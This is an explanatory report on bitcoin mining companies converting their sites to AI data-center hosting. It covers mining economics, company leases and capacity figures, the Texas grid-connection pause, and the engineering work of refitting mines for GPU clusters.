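# Bitcoin mining companies converting to AI data-center hosting

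## How bitcoin mines came to host AI computing

Since 2024, most of the large listed bitcoin miners in North America have started converting their sites to AI computing. Some rent powered buildings to AI firms, others buy AI chips and rent out the computing power, and at least one is leaving bitcoin altogether. By late November 2026, the mining company CleanSpark had signed a $6.6 billion AI lease, and PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) listed American Bitcoin and BitFuFu among the few bitcoin "pure plays" left. In this report, a converted miner is a company that built bitcoin mines and now uses some or all of its sites for AI.

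### What a mine is and what carries over

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Computers around the world keep copies of its ledger, and participants called miners compete to add a new batch of transactions about every ten minutes. The winner gets newly issued bitcoin plus the fees that users attach to their payments. To compete, a miner's machines run one guess after another through a fixed mathematical function, SHA-256, until an output falls below a target. The software resets the target about every two weeks so that batches keep arriving at the same pace however many machines are guessing. A miner's income therefore depends on the bitcoin price and on the miner's share of all the guessing worldwide. Its running costs are almost entirely electricity.

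The guessing machines contain ASICs, application-specific integrated circuits, which are chips built for one calculation. A mining ASIC can make hundreds of trillions of guesses a second and can do nothing else. Training an AI model is a different kind of work. The chips multiply very large tables of numbers, hold the results in memory, adjust billions of values and pass data to thousands of other chips, over and over for weeks. A mining ASIC has no circuits for that multiplication and almost no memory in which to keep a model, and new software cannot help, because the calculation is fixed in the wiring. AI companies mostly use GPUs, general parallel processors that began as graphics chips. (Some cryptocurrencies other than bitcoin once rewarded mining on GPUs, so a few mining firms, CoreWeave among them, already owned chips of the right general type.)

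The building is not worth much to an AI tenant either. Smolaks (2025), in *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*, described the typical mine for the Uptime Institute, a body that certifies data centers. Many mines have no standard server racks. Most lack backup cooling and power distribution, and they have no batteries or generators to carry them through a grid outage. Some of the equipment stands outdoors with a cover against the rain. Owners accepted this because an outage only cost them some coins and they regarded the machines as disposable. In Smolaks's account the miners brought two assets to the AI business, land zoned for industry and access to plentiful cheap power. In practice that means the plot, the substation that steps high-voltage power down, and the contract and cables that tie the site to the grid. Staff who know how to buy power and run a large electrical site stay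 useful too, though Smolaks found the companies hiring outside engineers and builders with hyperscale experience for the new halls. (A hyperscaler is one of the largest cloud and internet firms: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in most counts, Oracle.)

Company accounts support the distinction between site and chips. IREN, which is replacing ASICs with GPUs, booked $140.4 million in write-downs tied largely to retired mining hardware, according to nicosmid's *The 2026 Hashrate Contraction* (2026). The Block reported that in December 2026 Hut 8 agreed to pay American Bitcoin up to $460 million for its interests in certain sites, while American Bitcoin kept its mining machines. The price is weak evidence of the sites' market value because Hut 8 is American Bitcoin's majority shareholder, and all but $25 million of it depends on the sites being converted.

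### Why the owners switched

Roughly every four years, Bitcoin's software halves the number of new coins miners receive per batch of transactions. In April 2024 the reward fell from 6.25 bitcoin to 3.125, and the next halving is due in the first half of 2028. With everything else equal, a miner needs the price to double between halvings, or grow about 19% a year, to keep the same revenue. The economist Saifedean Ammous gives the same figure in CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* (2026), before counting what a miner could earn by selling its power to AI firms instead.

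The asset manager CoinShares estimated that listed miners spent an average of about $79,995 in cash to produce one bitcoin in the last quarter of 2025, according to The Block's *Bitcoin miners face breakeven pressure as AI pivot accelerates, CoinShares says* (2026). Its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was about $75,500. On November 25, 2026, a bitcoin sold for about $58,100, roughly a quarter below that cost, according to a German market report, *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026). These costs are averages, and a new machine on cheap power could still make money at that price. Each miner who switches off also leaves a larger share of the reward for the rest, which slows the decline in mining. But the network's total computing power was 8% lower than a year earlier, the first such annual fall since China banned mining in 2021.

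Meanwhile, large grid connections were becoming hard to get. A new one for hundreds of megawatts can take years of studies, approvals and construction, and a mine already has one in service. "The only place where you can get power and size is the miners," Brett Knoblauch of the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald told Weiss (2025), in *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map*. This is a stock analyst's judgement rather than a count of grid queues, and it favours the companies he follows, but leases signed since then are consistent with his view. Hut 8's newest lease, dated December 2026, relies on a grid connection that is already live, and the company plans to finish the AI build-out there in the second quarter of 2027.

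AI hosting's revenue advantage over mining is smaller than the industry has claimed. ETF Trends reported that CoinShares, which sells a fund of mining and power shares, claimed in its outlook for 2026 that AI contracts bring in three times as much per megawatt as mining. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy BlocksBridge, estimated a much smaller gap in early September 2026. It found that the median business in colocation, which means renting out powered, cooled space for tenants' own computers, earned about $175 per megawatt-hour of electricity. That was about 50% more than the $113 earned by Bitmain's older S21 Pro mining machine, but slightly less than the $179 earned by its newest, the S23 Hyd., the best machine on sale.

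These are estimates, and they are sensitive to when in a quarter a building starts earning revenue. As a rough check, Core Scientific (2026), the converted miner furthest along, reported in its third-quarter results that it was billing for 485 megawatts at the end of September 2026, which it equated with over $700 million in average annual revenue. Spread over every hour of the year, that is about $165 per megawatt-hour, well within the $140 to $200 range in which TheEnergyMag placed most landlords.

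AI hosting provides steadier income than mining. Miners measure their income by hashprice, the daily revenue from a fixed amount of computing power. It stood at $40.24 on October 1, 2026, and CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) put it at about $25.7 on November 30, a fall of 36% in two months. Revenue per megawatt-hour falls in proportion, from $179 to roughly $115 for the S23 Hyd. and to a little over $70 for the S21 Pro, while a tenant on a fixed lease owes the same rent. Leases run for ten years or more, and lenders will advance money against a tenant with good credit but not against next year's bitcoin price.

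The tenant often pays the electricity bill as well. In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific passed $35.1 million of power costs on to its colocation customers. Its colocation business had a gross margin of 59%, compared with minus 56% for its own mining, where power alone cost 83% of revenue (Core Scientific, 2026). The comparison makes mining look somewhat worse than it is, because a fleet that is shutting down spreads its staff and overheads over fewer coins. It also makes colocation look better than it is, because gross margin excludes interest, and Core Scientific's long-term debt rose from $1.1 billion to $4.3 billion in the first half of the year. Converting a mine replaces volatile income with steady income, but it requires very heavy spending on construction. Across the six landlords with recurring AI revenue in TheEnergyMag's sample, capital spending in one quarter was nearly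 15 times revenue.

### From one contract to an industry

Core Scientific's history covers most of how bitcoin mines came to host AI computing. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, after the bitcoin price slumped and power costs rose. It kept its machines running through the proceedings and emerged in January 2024. Two months later it signed its first contract with CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer, smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips). According to Core Scientific (2024), the contract was for space in a leased data center in Austin that had formerly housed Hewlett Packard, rather than in a converted mine. The conversions began with a set of 12-year contracts that June, in which Core Scientific agreed to modify several sites it already owned to house CoreWeave's GPUs.

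At that point Core Scientific presented AI as an addition to mining. *Core Scientific to quit Bitcoin mining by year-end as AI business surges* (Ng, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the company planned to wind mining down by 2028. In the first quarter of 2026 it wrote $266.5 million off its mining assets, blaming weak bitcoin prices and the falling resale value of the machines. On the November 5, 2026 earnings call, its finance chief, Jim Nygaard, said the wind-down would finish before the end of the year. According to CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027* (2026), nearly half the mining machines had gone offline since the end of 2025, and mining brought in 7.5% of third-quarter revenue.

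Other miners followed in 2025, at first with the same customer. Applied Digital planned a campus at Ellendale, North Dakota, for CoreWeave to lease. In July CoreWeave offered to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion in shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal in October. Knoblauch said in July that the hyperscalers had made no comparable deals with bitcoin miners, and thought they might doubt that miners could build anything so sophisticated. In December, however, the hyperscaler Google backed a 15-year, $7 billion lease that Hut 8 signed with Fluidstack, another neocloud, at Hut 8's River Bend campus in Louisiana. Google gave a credit backstop, a promise to pay the rent if the tenant cannot. The site is to support Anthropic, a leading AI developer. CoinShares had already counted $65 billion of announced contracts across the industry by October.

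In 2026, there were fewer intermediaries between bitcoin mining companies and AI developers. Hut 8 leased out its Beacon Point campus in Texas in two deals of $9.8 billion each, and in December it announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease directly with an unnamed developer of frontier AI models. The chipmaker AMD also anchored a partnership with Core Scientific, with 15-year agreements across five sites.

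The companies were moving into AI at different rates. In February 2026, analysts polled by Visible Alpha, a data service of S&P Global, expected AI and related computing to supply 71% of that year's revenue at IREN and Core Scientific and 70% at TeraWulf, but only 34% at Cipher and 13% at Riot (Ansari, 2026). Colocation supplied about 84% of Core Scientific's revenue in the first nine months of the year, above the full-year forecast.

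| Converted miner | Main AI locations | Business model |
|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | Texas, Georgia and five other US states | Colocation; leaving mining |
| IREN | Texas and British Columbia | Owns GPUs and rents out computing |
| Hut 8 | Louisiana and Texas | Leases sites to neoclouds and AI developers |
| Riot | Texas | Develops data centers for tenants; still mines |
| TeraWulf | New York and Texas | Colocation; still mines |
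| Applied Digital | North Dakota | Builds and leases data centers |

### Three roles and the question of a targeted rule

The business models in the table differ in how much of the AI operation the former miner controls, and three roles help distinguish them. The site owner holds the land, buildings and grid connection. The chip owner owns the AI processors installed there. The compute user, which may also be the chip owner, decides what runs on them. In Core Scientific's contracts with CoreWeave, Core Scientific is the site owner, CoreWeave is the chip owner, and the compute user may be one of CoreWeave's customers. IREN is both site owner and chip owner. TheEnergyMag estimated IREN's AI revenue at $807 per megawatt-hour, more than four times a typical landlord's, because the customer is paying for the processors, network and software as well as the space. The chip owner also carries the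 risk that its chips will stand idle or go out of date. Bitdeer, another miner that rents out GPUs, had the highest AI revenue per megawatt-hour in the group, but the segment still cost more than it earned.

Regulators are interested in large clusters of AI chips because only a very large cluster can train the most capable models in a useful time, and those models may help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. Officials can also find these clusters, because they fill buildings, draw as much power as a town, and use chips from a handful of suppliers.

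A government that wants to supervise frontier-scale training, meaning runs that use about as much computation as the largest known runs of their time, could write a rule that applies only to hyperscalers and leading AI developers. Such a rule would keep the number of regulated firms small and spare everyone else the paperwork, and it works as long as no one else can do training at that scale. Converted miners put that assumption in some doubt, since none of them was in the AI business a few years ago and several now hold sites that leading developers want to use. This raises the question of whether a conversion adds a party that could train a frontier model without being covered by the rule.

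A mining company that leases out its site but owns no chips cannot train AI models there, and if its tenant is Google or Anthropic, the rule already covers the tenant. The harder cases are a miner that owns its GPUs, as IREN does, and a neocloud that fills a former mine with chips and can rent them to anyone.

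## Establishing how much power a site can deliver

Electricity limits how large an AI cluster a site can hold, and converted miners publish very large power figures. IREN (2026) reported 5 gigawatts (5,000 megawatts) of "secured" power in its May 2026 results, and in August it handed Microsoft a finished 50-megawatt hall. The 5 gigawatts include grid power for sites on two continents, some of it not due before 2028, while the 50 megawatts were ready for computers that month. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, estimates that one megawatt covers about 250 homes at peak demand, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

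### From pipeline to billing

A company's megawatts can belong to any of six categories. From loosest to firmest, they are:

1. Pipeline: land the company controls or hopes to control, and applications it has filed for grid connections.
2. Approved or "secured" power: megawatts that a utility or grid operator has agreed to supply, often years ahead.
3. Energized utility capacity: utility capacity is the most that the grid connection may draw for the whole site, and it is energized once the substation is live.
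4. Contracted IT capacity: IT capacity is the power left for the computing equipment after cooling and losses, and it is contracted once a customer has signed for it.
5. Delivered capacity: finished halls that the customer has accepted.
6. Capacity being billed: megawatts for which the customer now owes rent.

A site need not pass through these stages in order. Hut 8 leased out all of its Beacon Point campus in Texas before the site had any grid power. When it announced the first lease there in May 2026, the company had a signed connection agreement for 1,000 MW and expected the first electricity in the first quarter of 2027 (Hut 8, 2026). A signed lease is good evidence of demand but little evidence of when the power will arrive.

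Companies also label power capacity inconsistently. BitcoinMiningStock's *AI Data Centers*, a tracker of listed firms, uses "energized" only for halls that are built, powered and running customers' work, while Hut 8 uses it for a live grid connection that doesn't yet supply an AI hall. In a February 2025 release, Core Scientific used "contracted" both for the 1.3 GW of power it had arranged to receive, including 400 MW set aside for its bitcoin mining, and for the 590 MW of computing load that CoreWeave had signed for. In its May release, IREN calls the same 5 GW both a "secured power portfolio" and a "data center pipeline".

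Pipeline figures should be discounted the most. Hut 8 (2026) reported a development pipeline of 8,500 MW at the end of 2025, when it had leased out 245 MW of IT capacity. Applications for grid connections cost little compared with what they may be worth, and developers file the same project in several places. Requests for large connections in Texas had reached 474 GW by August 2026, more than five times the state grid's record demand. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*).

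Secured power is more certain, but it can still be years away. IREN's secured power passed 4.5 GW in February 2026 when the company added a 1.6 GW site in Oklahoma. The site's grid studies were complete, and IREN (2026) expected its power to start ramping up in 2028.

### Hut 8: from utility capacity to IT capacity

In July 2026, Hut 8 (2026) had contracts for 949 MW of IT capacity, supported by 1,330 MW of utility capacity. Dividing one by the other gives 71%, so for every 100 MW the grid connection may draw, about 71 MW reaches the tenants' computers. The total combines two campuses:

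- Beacon Point: 704 MW of IT capacity on 1,000 MW of utility capacity, or 70%.
- River Bend, in Louisiana: 245 MW on 330 MW, or 74%.

The remaining utility capacity runs the cooling, is lost as heat in transformers and cables, or is held in reserve for the hottest days. The share available for computing also depends on the design. Hut 8 redesigned the first hall at Beacon Point around a standard Nvidia layout and fitted 57% more IT capacity on the same land with the same utility capacity. If that hall now matches the campus average of 71%, the old design would have put only about 45% of its utility capacity into computing. Applying Hut 8's 71% to another company's mine without seeing the plans is therefore a guess.

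In December Hut 8 added the lease with an unnamed frontier developer, supported by about 200 MW of utility capacity, which brought the utility total to 1,530 MW. Adding the 200 MW to the 949 MW of IT capacity would overstate the computing power on offer, because the 200 MW is utility capacity. At the ratios of the two existing campuses, it would support roughly 140 to 150 MW of IT capacity. This is an estimate, and the ratio may differ because Hut 8 is designing the new halls itself.

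On Hut 8's own schedule, none of its contracted AI capacity was due to be running at the start of December 2026. Hut 8 (2025) planned the first hall at River Bend for the second quarter of 2027. The first hall at Beacon Point should follow in the third quarter, and the second phase there should begin delivery in the second quarter of 2028. Fluidstack, the tenant at River Bend, also holds a right of first offer on up to 1,000 MW more, but that capacity depends on the site obtaining more power and should be counted as pipeline.

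River Bend and Beacon Point are greenfield developments, although Hut 8 first planned Beacon Point for its mining affiliate, American Bitcoin. Only the 200 MW in the December lease comes from connections that already carry power. Coin Insider's *Hut 8 Signs $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease* noted that Hut 8 had not named the site. American Bitcoin had received 45 days' notice to remove machines using about 200 MW. The matching figures suggest that the AI tenant is replacing the miners, which would make this the only conversion of a working mine among Hut 8's AI leases. The 200 MW is due in the same quarter as River Bend, although Hut 8 leased out River Bend a year earlier.

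### Core Scientific: from contract to rent

Core Scientific has gone further and can report capacity in the last category. It has contracted about 590 MW to CoreWeave. In 2025 it described this capacity as "critical IT load", so the figure excludes power for cooling. On September 30, 2026, it was billing for 485 MW, or 82% of the contracted amount. The company says billed capacity rose from 120 MW at the start of the year to 225 MW in the first quarter and 395 MW at the end of June. When CryptoPotato reported on the November earnings call, the remaining 105 MW or so was in commissioning, the testing of power and cooling before a tenant takes over.

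AMD has contracted another 530 MW. The first of this capacity is due in the first half of 2027, about half by the end of that year, and the rest during 2028, according to MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. AMD also has exclusive rights to reserve about 1.9 GW more but has not committed to it. Most of the deadlines for doing so fall in 2027, and the last is at the end of 2028.

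The announcement by Core Scientific and AMD combined contracted and reserved capacity into a headline figure of "up to 2.5 gigawatts". About a fifth of that is under contract. Core Scientific's total of about 1.1 GW leased is a better guide because it includes the CoreWeave and AMD contracts but not the reservation. At the end of September, tenants were paying for about 43% of that 1.1 GW.

Billing is the best public evidence that capacity exists, because it means a tenant has accepted the hall and owes rent. A tenant renting 100 MW owes the same rent even if it is still installing processors or running them below full power, so billed capacity doesn't measure how much electricity the chips use. It is an upper limit on the size of the cluster that the delivered halls can hold.

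### IREN: 5 gigawatts and 480 megawatts

In May, IREN was targeting 480 MW by the end of 2026, less than 10% of the 5 GW it called secured, and 1,210 MW for 2027. In August, IREN (2026) gave its targets in IT capacity instead, at about 0.3 GW for 2026 and 0.8 GW for 2027. The new figures are about two-thirds of the old ones. Switching from utility to IT capacity would explain roughly that difference, but IREN may also have reduced its plans.

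In August Microsoft accepted Horizon 1, a 50 MW hall and the first of four at IREN's campus in Childress, Texas. IREN expected to deliver the other three in the last quarter of 2026. By November, most of the extra capacity at Horizon, and at Mackenzie in British Columbia, was not due until late December or early 2027, according to the German market report *IREN-Aktie springt zweistellig hoch*. The company blamed slow suppliers and a design change that Microsoft had requested. A delay of a month or two is enough to make a claim about capacity "in 2026" wrong, though it matters little for a business plan.

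A site can have power for a year or longer before it has a building able to use it, so a live substation doesn't show that the site is ready to host AI computing. IREN had energized the substation at Sweetwater 1, in West Texas, by early May 2026, but the first AI capacity there was part of its 2027 target, with more to follow from 2028.

### Power that the grid can take back

A mine's power supply may also be less firm than an AI tenant needs. A mine loses only some coins in an outage, so its operator can shut down within minutes when power is scarce, and miners earn money by doing so. A miner with a fixed-price supply contract can sell its electricity back when the market price jumps, and a grid operator may pay it to stand ready to switch off, much as it pays a power plant to stand ready to start. Large customers in Texas have also cut their share of transmission costs by using little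 power during a few summer peaks.

AI hosting does not fit this pattern well. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, and a power cut to one hall can stop all of them until the operators restart the run from its last saved checkpoint. Customers who have paid for scarce GPUs also want them working every hour of the year.

A connection approved on condition that the mine shuts down at peak hours is worth less to an AI tenant than a firm connection of the same size. The site owner can ask the utility for firm service, which may require new lines, or build its own backup at considerable cost. Hut 8 describes the capacity behind its December lease as "energized, interconnected utility capacity", which doesn't specify whether the service is firm. The connection agreement or the utility's tariff should show which kind of service a site has.

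Grid operators are asking new AI sites to accept some of the same interruptions. According to Kern, a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires new large users to accept disconnection in an emergency. Outside Texas, six regional grid operators have proposed rules for large users in response to June 2026 orders from the federal energy regulator. The regulator wanted them to consider flexible service for users that can reduce their demand on request, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The proposals differ by region. If they take effect, a former miner that knows how to run a site around interruptions could have a small advantage over an ordinary data-center developer.

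### How Texas connects large sites, and what it paused

Core Scientific, IREN, Hut 8 and Riot all have sites in Texas, where any customer that wants 75 MW or more from the state's main grid needs ERCOT's approval. In June 2026 the state approved a process for studying these requests in groups, the first of which is called Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*).

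The developer applies through the local transmission company, attests that its project meets the entry conditions and posts financial security. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most projects in Batch Zero had to post $50,000 per megawatt by July 24. That is $50 million for a 1,000 MW site. ERCOT then separates the projects advanced enough to take as given from those it still has to study, and works out how much power it can allocate to each. A stability assessment follows before a site may switch on. Under draft rules, a developer who withdrew would recover only 20% of the security left after costs, so a place in the batch is much better evidence of intent than a place in the 474 GW queue.

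On August 3, before ERCOT had classified any project, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission to audit data centers and approve no new connections until the audit was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) listed what each developer had to disclose, including its financing, power and water use, and who owns and controls the project.

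Lawyers at first read the order broadly. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) took it to cover every data center in ERCOT's queue, crypto mines among them, whatever its size. ERCOT's filing a week later was narrower. As Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* explains, the pause works differently for different sites:

- Data centers and mines of 75 MW or more that are waiting for a connection go through an audit of their eligibility and a survey of their effects on the community. ERCOT will not let them switch on until it has verified them.
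- Those between 25 and 75 MW that have not yet energized only answer the survey.
- Sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as those around El Paso, and sites that run entirely on their own power plants may escape the order.

The pause could therefore delay a campus with a signed agreement and a signed tenant. ERCOT counted six projects due to switch on in the first quarter of 2027 and up to 17 in the second. It allowed them to continue with the stability assessment, but not to draw power before verification. Beacon Point, with 1,000 MW of utility capacity, has first power planned for early 2027, within that period.

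A mine that already draws power appears to be exempt as long as it stays within its approved megawatts, because both parts of the audit concern sites that are still waiting to connect. An expansion would be a new request. The wording leaves unclear whether a mine that replaces its ASICs with GPUs, at the same number of megawatts, counts as a new load. This matters to ERCOT because it asks applicants for models of how their equipment behaves during grid disturbances, and GPUs with batteries will not behave like mining machines. The mine's owner should get the utility's answer in writing before promising a tenant a date.

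In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing air and other permits for the projects under audit. Kern reported that the agency resumed normal reviews on November 16. Backup generators generally need air permits, so a mine already connected to the grid could still have had to wait for one if the agency treated its conversion as a new data center.

KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects had answered by December 3, and that ERCOT planned to finish by December 10 and present its findings on December 17. Uncertainty may continue after the audit because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, 2027, has pledged a moratorium of her own. If it also spares sites that are already connected, existing mines will become more attractive to AI tenants.

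### Checking the claims from outside

Company filings are the natural place to start, and their statements about the past are more reliable than their plans. Core Scientific reports its billed megawatts alongside the revenue they produce, and colocation revenue rose from $77.5 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $215.4 million in the third as billing grew. A target for 2028 can't be checked against revenue in this way, and the releases include long legal warnings about such forecasts. Press coverage rarely provides an independent check. CNA, for example, reported Hut 8's 949 and 1,330 MW in July and attributed both figures to the company.

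There is little official data on individual sites. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that before the audit, the Texas commission asked 377 data-center firms about their water and power use and received 28 replies. The audit drew a far better response, but publication of individual answers is voluntary, and by December 3 only six of more than 400 projects had indicated they were willing to have theirs published. Permit applications can fill part of the gap. An application to build a hall or run generators describes the equipment and often the phases of construction, though the owner may build less than it describes.

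Satellite images show what has been built at a site. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, uses them for its public database of the largest AI data centers, described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment has to match the power. Epoch AI's researchers identify and measure the chillers and cooling towers in the images, infer the power of the whole facility, and compare the result with permits and company statements. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, so dividing by 1.3 gives a rough figure for the computers.

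The same factor is useful for checking company figures. Hut 8's 949 MW of IT capacity would need about 1,230 MW of facility power, which is within its 1,330 MW of utility capacity. Core Scientific's 590 MW for CoreWeave would need about 770 MW, and in 2025 the company planned to devote about 900 MW of gross power to AI. Neither claim looks inflated on this measure, although the check only shows that each company's figures are internally consistent.

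Epoch AI writes that the method works "within surprisingly narrow margins" but gives no figure for them. Errors can come from spare chillers and from the 1.3 ratio, which is an average. Using Hut 8's ratio of utility to IT capacity, 1.4, would lower the estimate of IT power by about 7%, not counting any mistakes in reading the images. Satellite images also cannot show whether a cooled hall contains chips. Epoch AI estimated that the last two of eight buildings at the Abilene, Texas, campus that OpenAI uses came online around November 1, 2026, but Kern noted that Oracle had not confirmed this.

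For converted mines, the pictures may be more useful for spotting a conversion than for measuring a site's power. Many mines cool their machines with outside air and fans and have no chillers to count, so the method gives little information about a mine's power while it is still mining. New rows of chillers beside an old mine are a strong sign that its owner is preparing for AI. The database began with 13 of the largest American sites, several of them close to a gigawatt, and a 50 MW hall is much smaller and may be harder to assess.

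The table keeps each category on its own row, because the figures overlap and adding them would count the same power twice.

| Company | Category | Capacity | Date of figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8 | Pipeline | 8,500 MW | December 31, 2025 | Planned |
| Hut 8 | Utility capacity behind AI leases | 1,530 MW | December 1, 2026 | About 200 MW reported as energized |
| Hut 8 | Contracted IT capacity, without the December lease | 949 MW | July 20, 2026 | First hall due in the second quarter of 2027 |
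| Core Scientific | Reserved by AMD | About 1.9 GW | November 5, 2026 | Not contracted |
| Core Scientific | Contracted to AMD | 530 MW | November 5, 2026 | First delivery due in the first half of 2027 |
| Core Scientific | Contracted IT capacity, CoreWeave | 590 MW | November 5, 2026 | Remainder due by early 2027 |
| Core Scientific | Being billed, part of the CoreWeave contract | 485 MW | September 30, 2026 | Tenant paying |
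| IREN | "Secured" power | 5 GW | May 7, 2026 | Some not due before 2028 |
| IREN | Target for IT capacity by the end of 2026 | About 0.3 GW | August 27, 2026 | Part likely to slip into 2027 |
| IREN | Delivered IT capacity, Horizon 1 only | 50 MW | August 2026 | In service for Microsoft |

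## Rebuilding a mine for AI chips

A grid connection brings power only as far as the substation, so a miner converting to AI hosting has to build or replace most of the rest of the site. An ordinary air-cooled mining machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts (kW) and sits on a shelf in front of a fan. Smolaks puts Nvidia's current rack-scale systems, which are cabinets of closely linked AI chips, at 130 kW and above, so one cabinet draws at least as much power as about 37 mining machines.

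Mines can also stop far more often than AI halls. Riot's mining fleet ran at 86% utilization in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Riot Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025), equivalent to about 51 idle days a year. Some of this idle time was deliberate, because Riot earns credits for switching off when power is scarce. AI tenants usually want a hall that is "concurrently maintainable", meaning staff can take any pump, cable or generator out of service without stopping the computers. The Uptime Institute's Tier III standard requires this, and the industry often associates the standard with 99.982% availability, or about an hour and a half of downtime a year.

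### The work in order

Crews take out the mining machines first, and the site earns less until the new chips are running. In the quarter to March 2026, IREN's revenue fell by $39.9 million. The company blamed a lower bitcoin price and the removal of mining machines before the replacement GPUs were earning revenue. AI revenue made up for the decline later in the year. IBTimes AU's *IREN Stock Rebounds 23% From 52-Week Low* (2026) reported that mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million in the quarter to September, while AI revenue rose from $71 million to $200 million. IREN expects to largely finish the switch by December 31, according to wallstreet-online's *IREN verliert 17 Prozent* (2026).

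A company that removes machines early has to write them off early, unless it can sell them or move them to another mine. At the end of June, Riot Platforms (2026) still had $472 million of depreciation to charge on its mining machines, some of it as late as 2029.

The owner then has to decide whether to keep the building. A typical mining hall is a light steel shed where fans pull outside air and dust across shelves of machines. A loaded Nvidia rack weighs well over a tonne, so the floor may need strengthening. The owner also has to seal the walls, filter the air and find room for pipes and cable trays. Building a new hall beside the old one is often simpler.

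The electrical equipment on the high-voltage side is the most reusable part of a mine. The substation, the medium-voltage lines and sometimes the transformers can stay. Under Riot's newest lease, at Corsicana in Texas, for example, the company will own and maintain the high- and medium-voltage equipment, and the tenant will supply almost everything downstream of it (Riot Platforms, 2026). Inside the hall, a mine's wiring runs by a single path to rows of small machines, whereas an AI hall needs heavy conductors to each rack and usually a second path for use during repairs. At Applied Digital's Ellendale campus, two separate utility feeds supply the first building.

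Most mines have no backup power, so the owner has to buy a complete system. Batteries power the site for the seconds or minutes until diesel or gas generators start. Smolaks warned in 2025 that large AI campuses could exhaust the stock of big generators, transformers and battery systems and lengthen the wait for everyone. Permits can also delay the generators. MarketBeat reported that by November 2026 Core Scientific had stormwater permits for its Pecos and Hunt sites in Texas but was still working through the air permits for their backup generators. Management expected the generators to qualify for "permit by rule", a simpler route for equipment that meets standard conditions.

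Cooling needs the largest change. Most mines blow air over the machines. According to The Energy Mag's *Riot Platforms Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026), Riot uses immersion cooling in Texas and Kentucky, in which the machines sit in tanks of fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. Neither system suits a 130 kW rack. Nvidia's densest racks use direct-to-chip cooling, in which coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the processors. A second loop then carries the heat to equipment outside the hall, which releases it. An immersion-cooled mine may be able to reuse some of its outdoor coolers, but its tanks don't fit AI racks. The cooling also needs its own backup, because a rack this dense overheats very quickly once the coolant stops. Applied Digital planned to store 360,000 gallons of chilled water at Ellendale as backup.

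Air can still cool less dense AI servers. An air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs draws about 14 kW, and the operator can space such servers far enough apart for the hall's airflow to cool them. This requires more floor space and longer cables for each GPU.

A mine has almost no network to reuse. Its machines receive a short description of the next batch of transactions and occasionally send back a result, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. In a training run, one slow link can hold up all the other GPUs, so the chip owner has to install switches and a dense optical fiber network inside the hall. The site may also need new external fiber connections. Miners chose their locations for cheap power, as Smolaks notes, rather than for closeness to customers or network hubs. This remoteness matters less for training, which can run far from users, than for services that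 must respond to people quickly.

Finally, the owner installs the chips, and engineers run the power and cooling at full load, simulate failures, and then check that the GPUs reach the expected speed as one system. Horizon 1, IREN's first liquid-cooled hall at Childress, Texas, entered service with "NVIDIA Exemplar status", which Nvidia gives to installations that meet its performance benchmarks. That status is better evidence that the cluster works than a finished building would be, although Nvidia is also IREN's supplier, customer and potential shareholder.

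The owner may have to redo some of this work for newer chips. In mid-2025, Nvidia planned to ship systems drawing more than 500 kW per rack by the end of 2027. Applied Digital designed its Ellendale site for 300 kW or more per rack. A hall built only for today's 130 kW racks could still run them for years, but the next generation of chips might require new pipes and power lines.

### Refitting a hall, replacing it or starting on new land

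Some miners convert their sites in the strict sense, reusing the buildings as well as the power for AI chips. IREN is replacing ASICs with air-cooled GPUs in its air-cooled mining halls at Prince George and Mackenzie in British Columbia and in part of its Childress campus. At Childress, it is preparing 60 MW of existing halls for Blackwell GPUs under a five-year, $3.4 billion contract with Nvidia. IREN expects the contract to start ramping up in early 2027. Riot's first 25 MW for AMD, at its Rockdale mine in Texas, is also a refit.

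Refitted halls seem to be competitive as a business. The Nvidia contract is worth about $11 million a year per megawatt. IREN expects an average of $1.9 billion a year from Microsoft for the four Horizon halls, or about $9.5 million per megawatt if all four match the first hall's 50 MW. Differences in the chips or a rise in prices between the two contracts may explain part of the gap.

The refits are less suitable for large training clusters. Nvidia's fastest links typically join eight GPUs in an air-cooled server, compared with 72 in one of its liquid-cooled racks, so a model too large for eight GPUs has to send more of its traffic over the slower network between servers. The roughly 74,000 GPUs that IREN plans outside its Microsoft contract are also spread across sites in British Columbia and Texas. Training in a refitted hall is still possible, and a refit can be much larger than Riot's,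 as at Helios, a former mine in West Texas.

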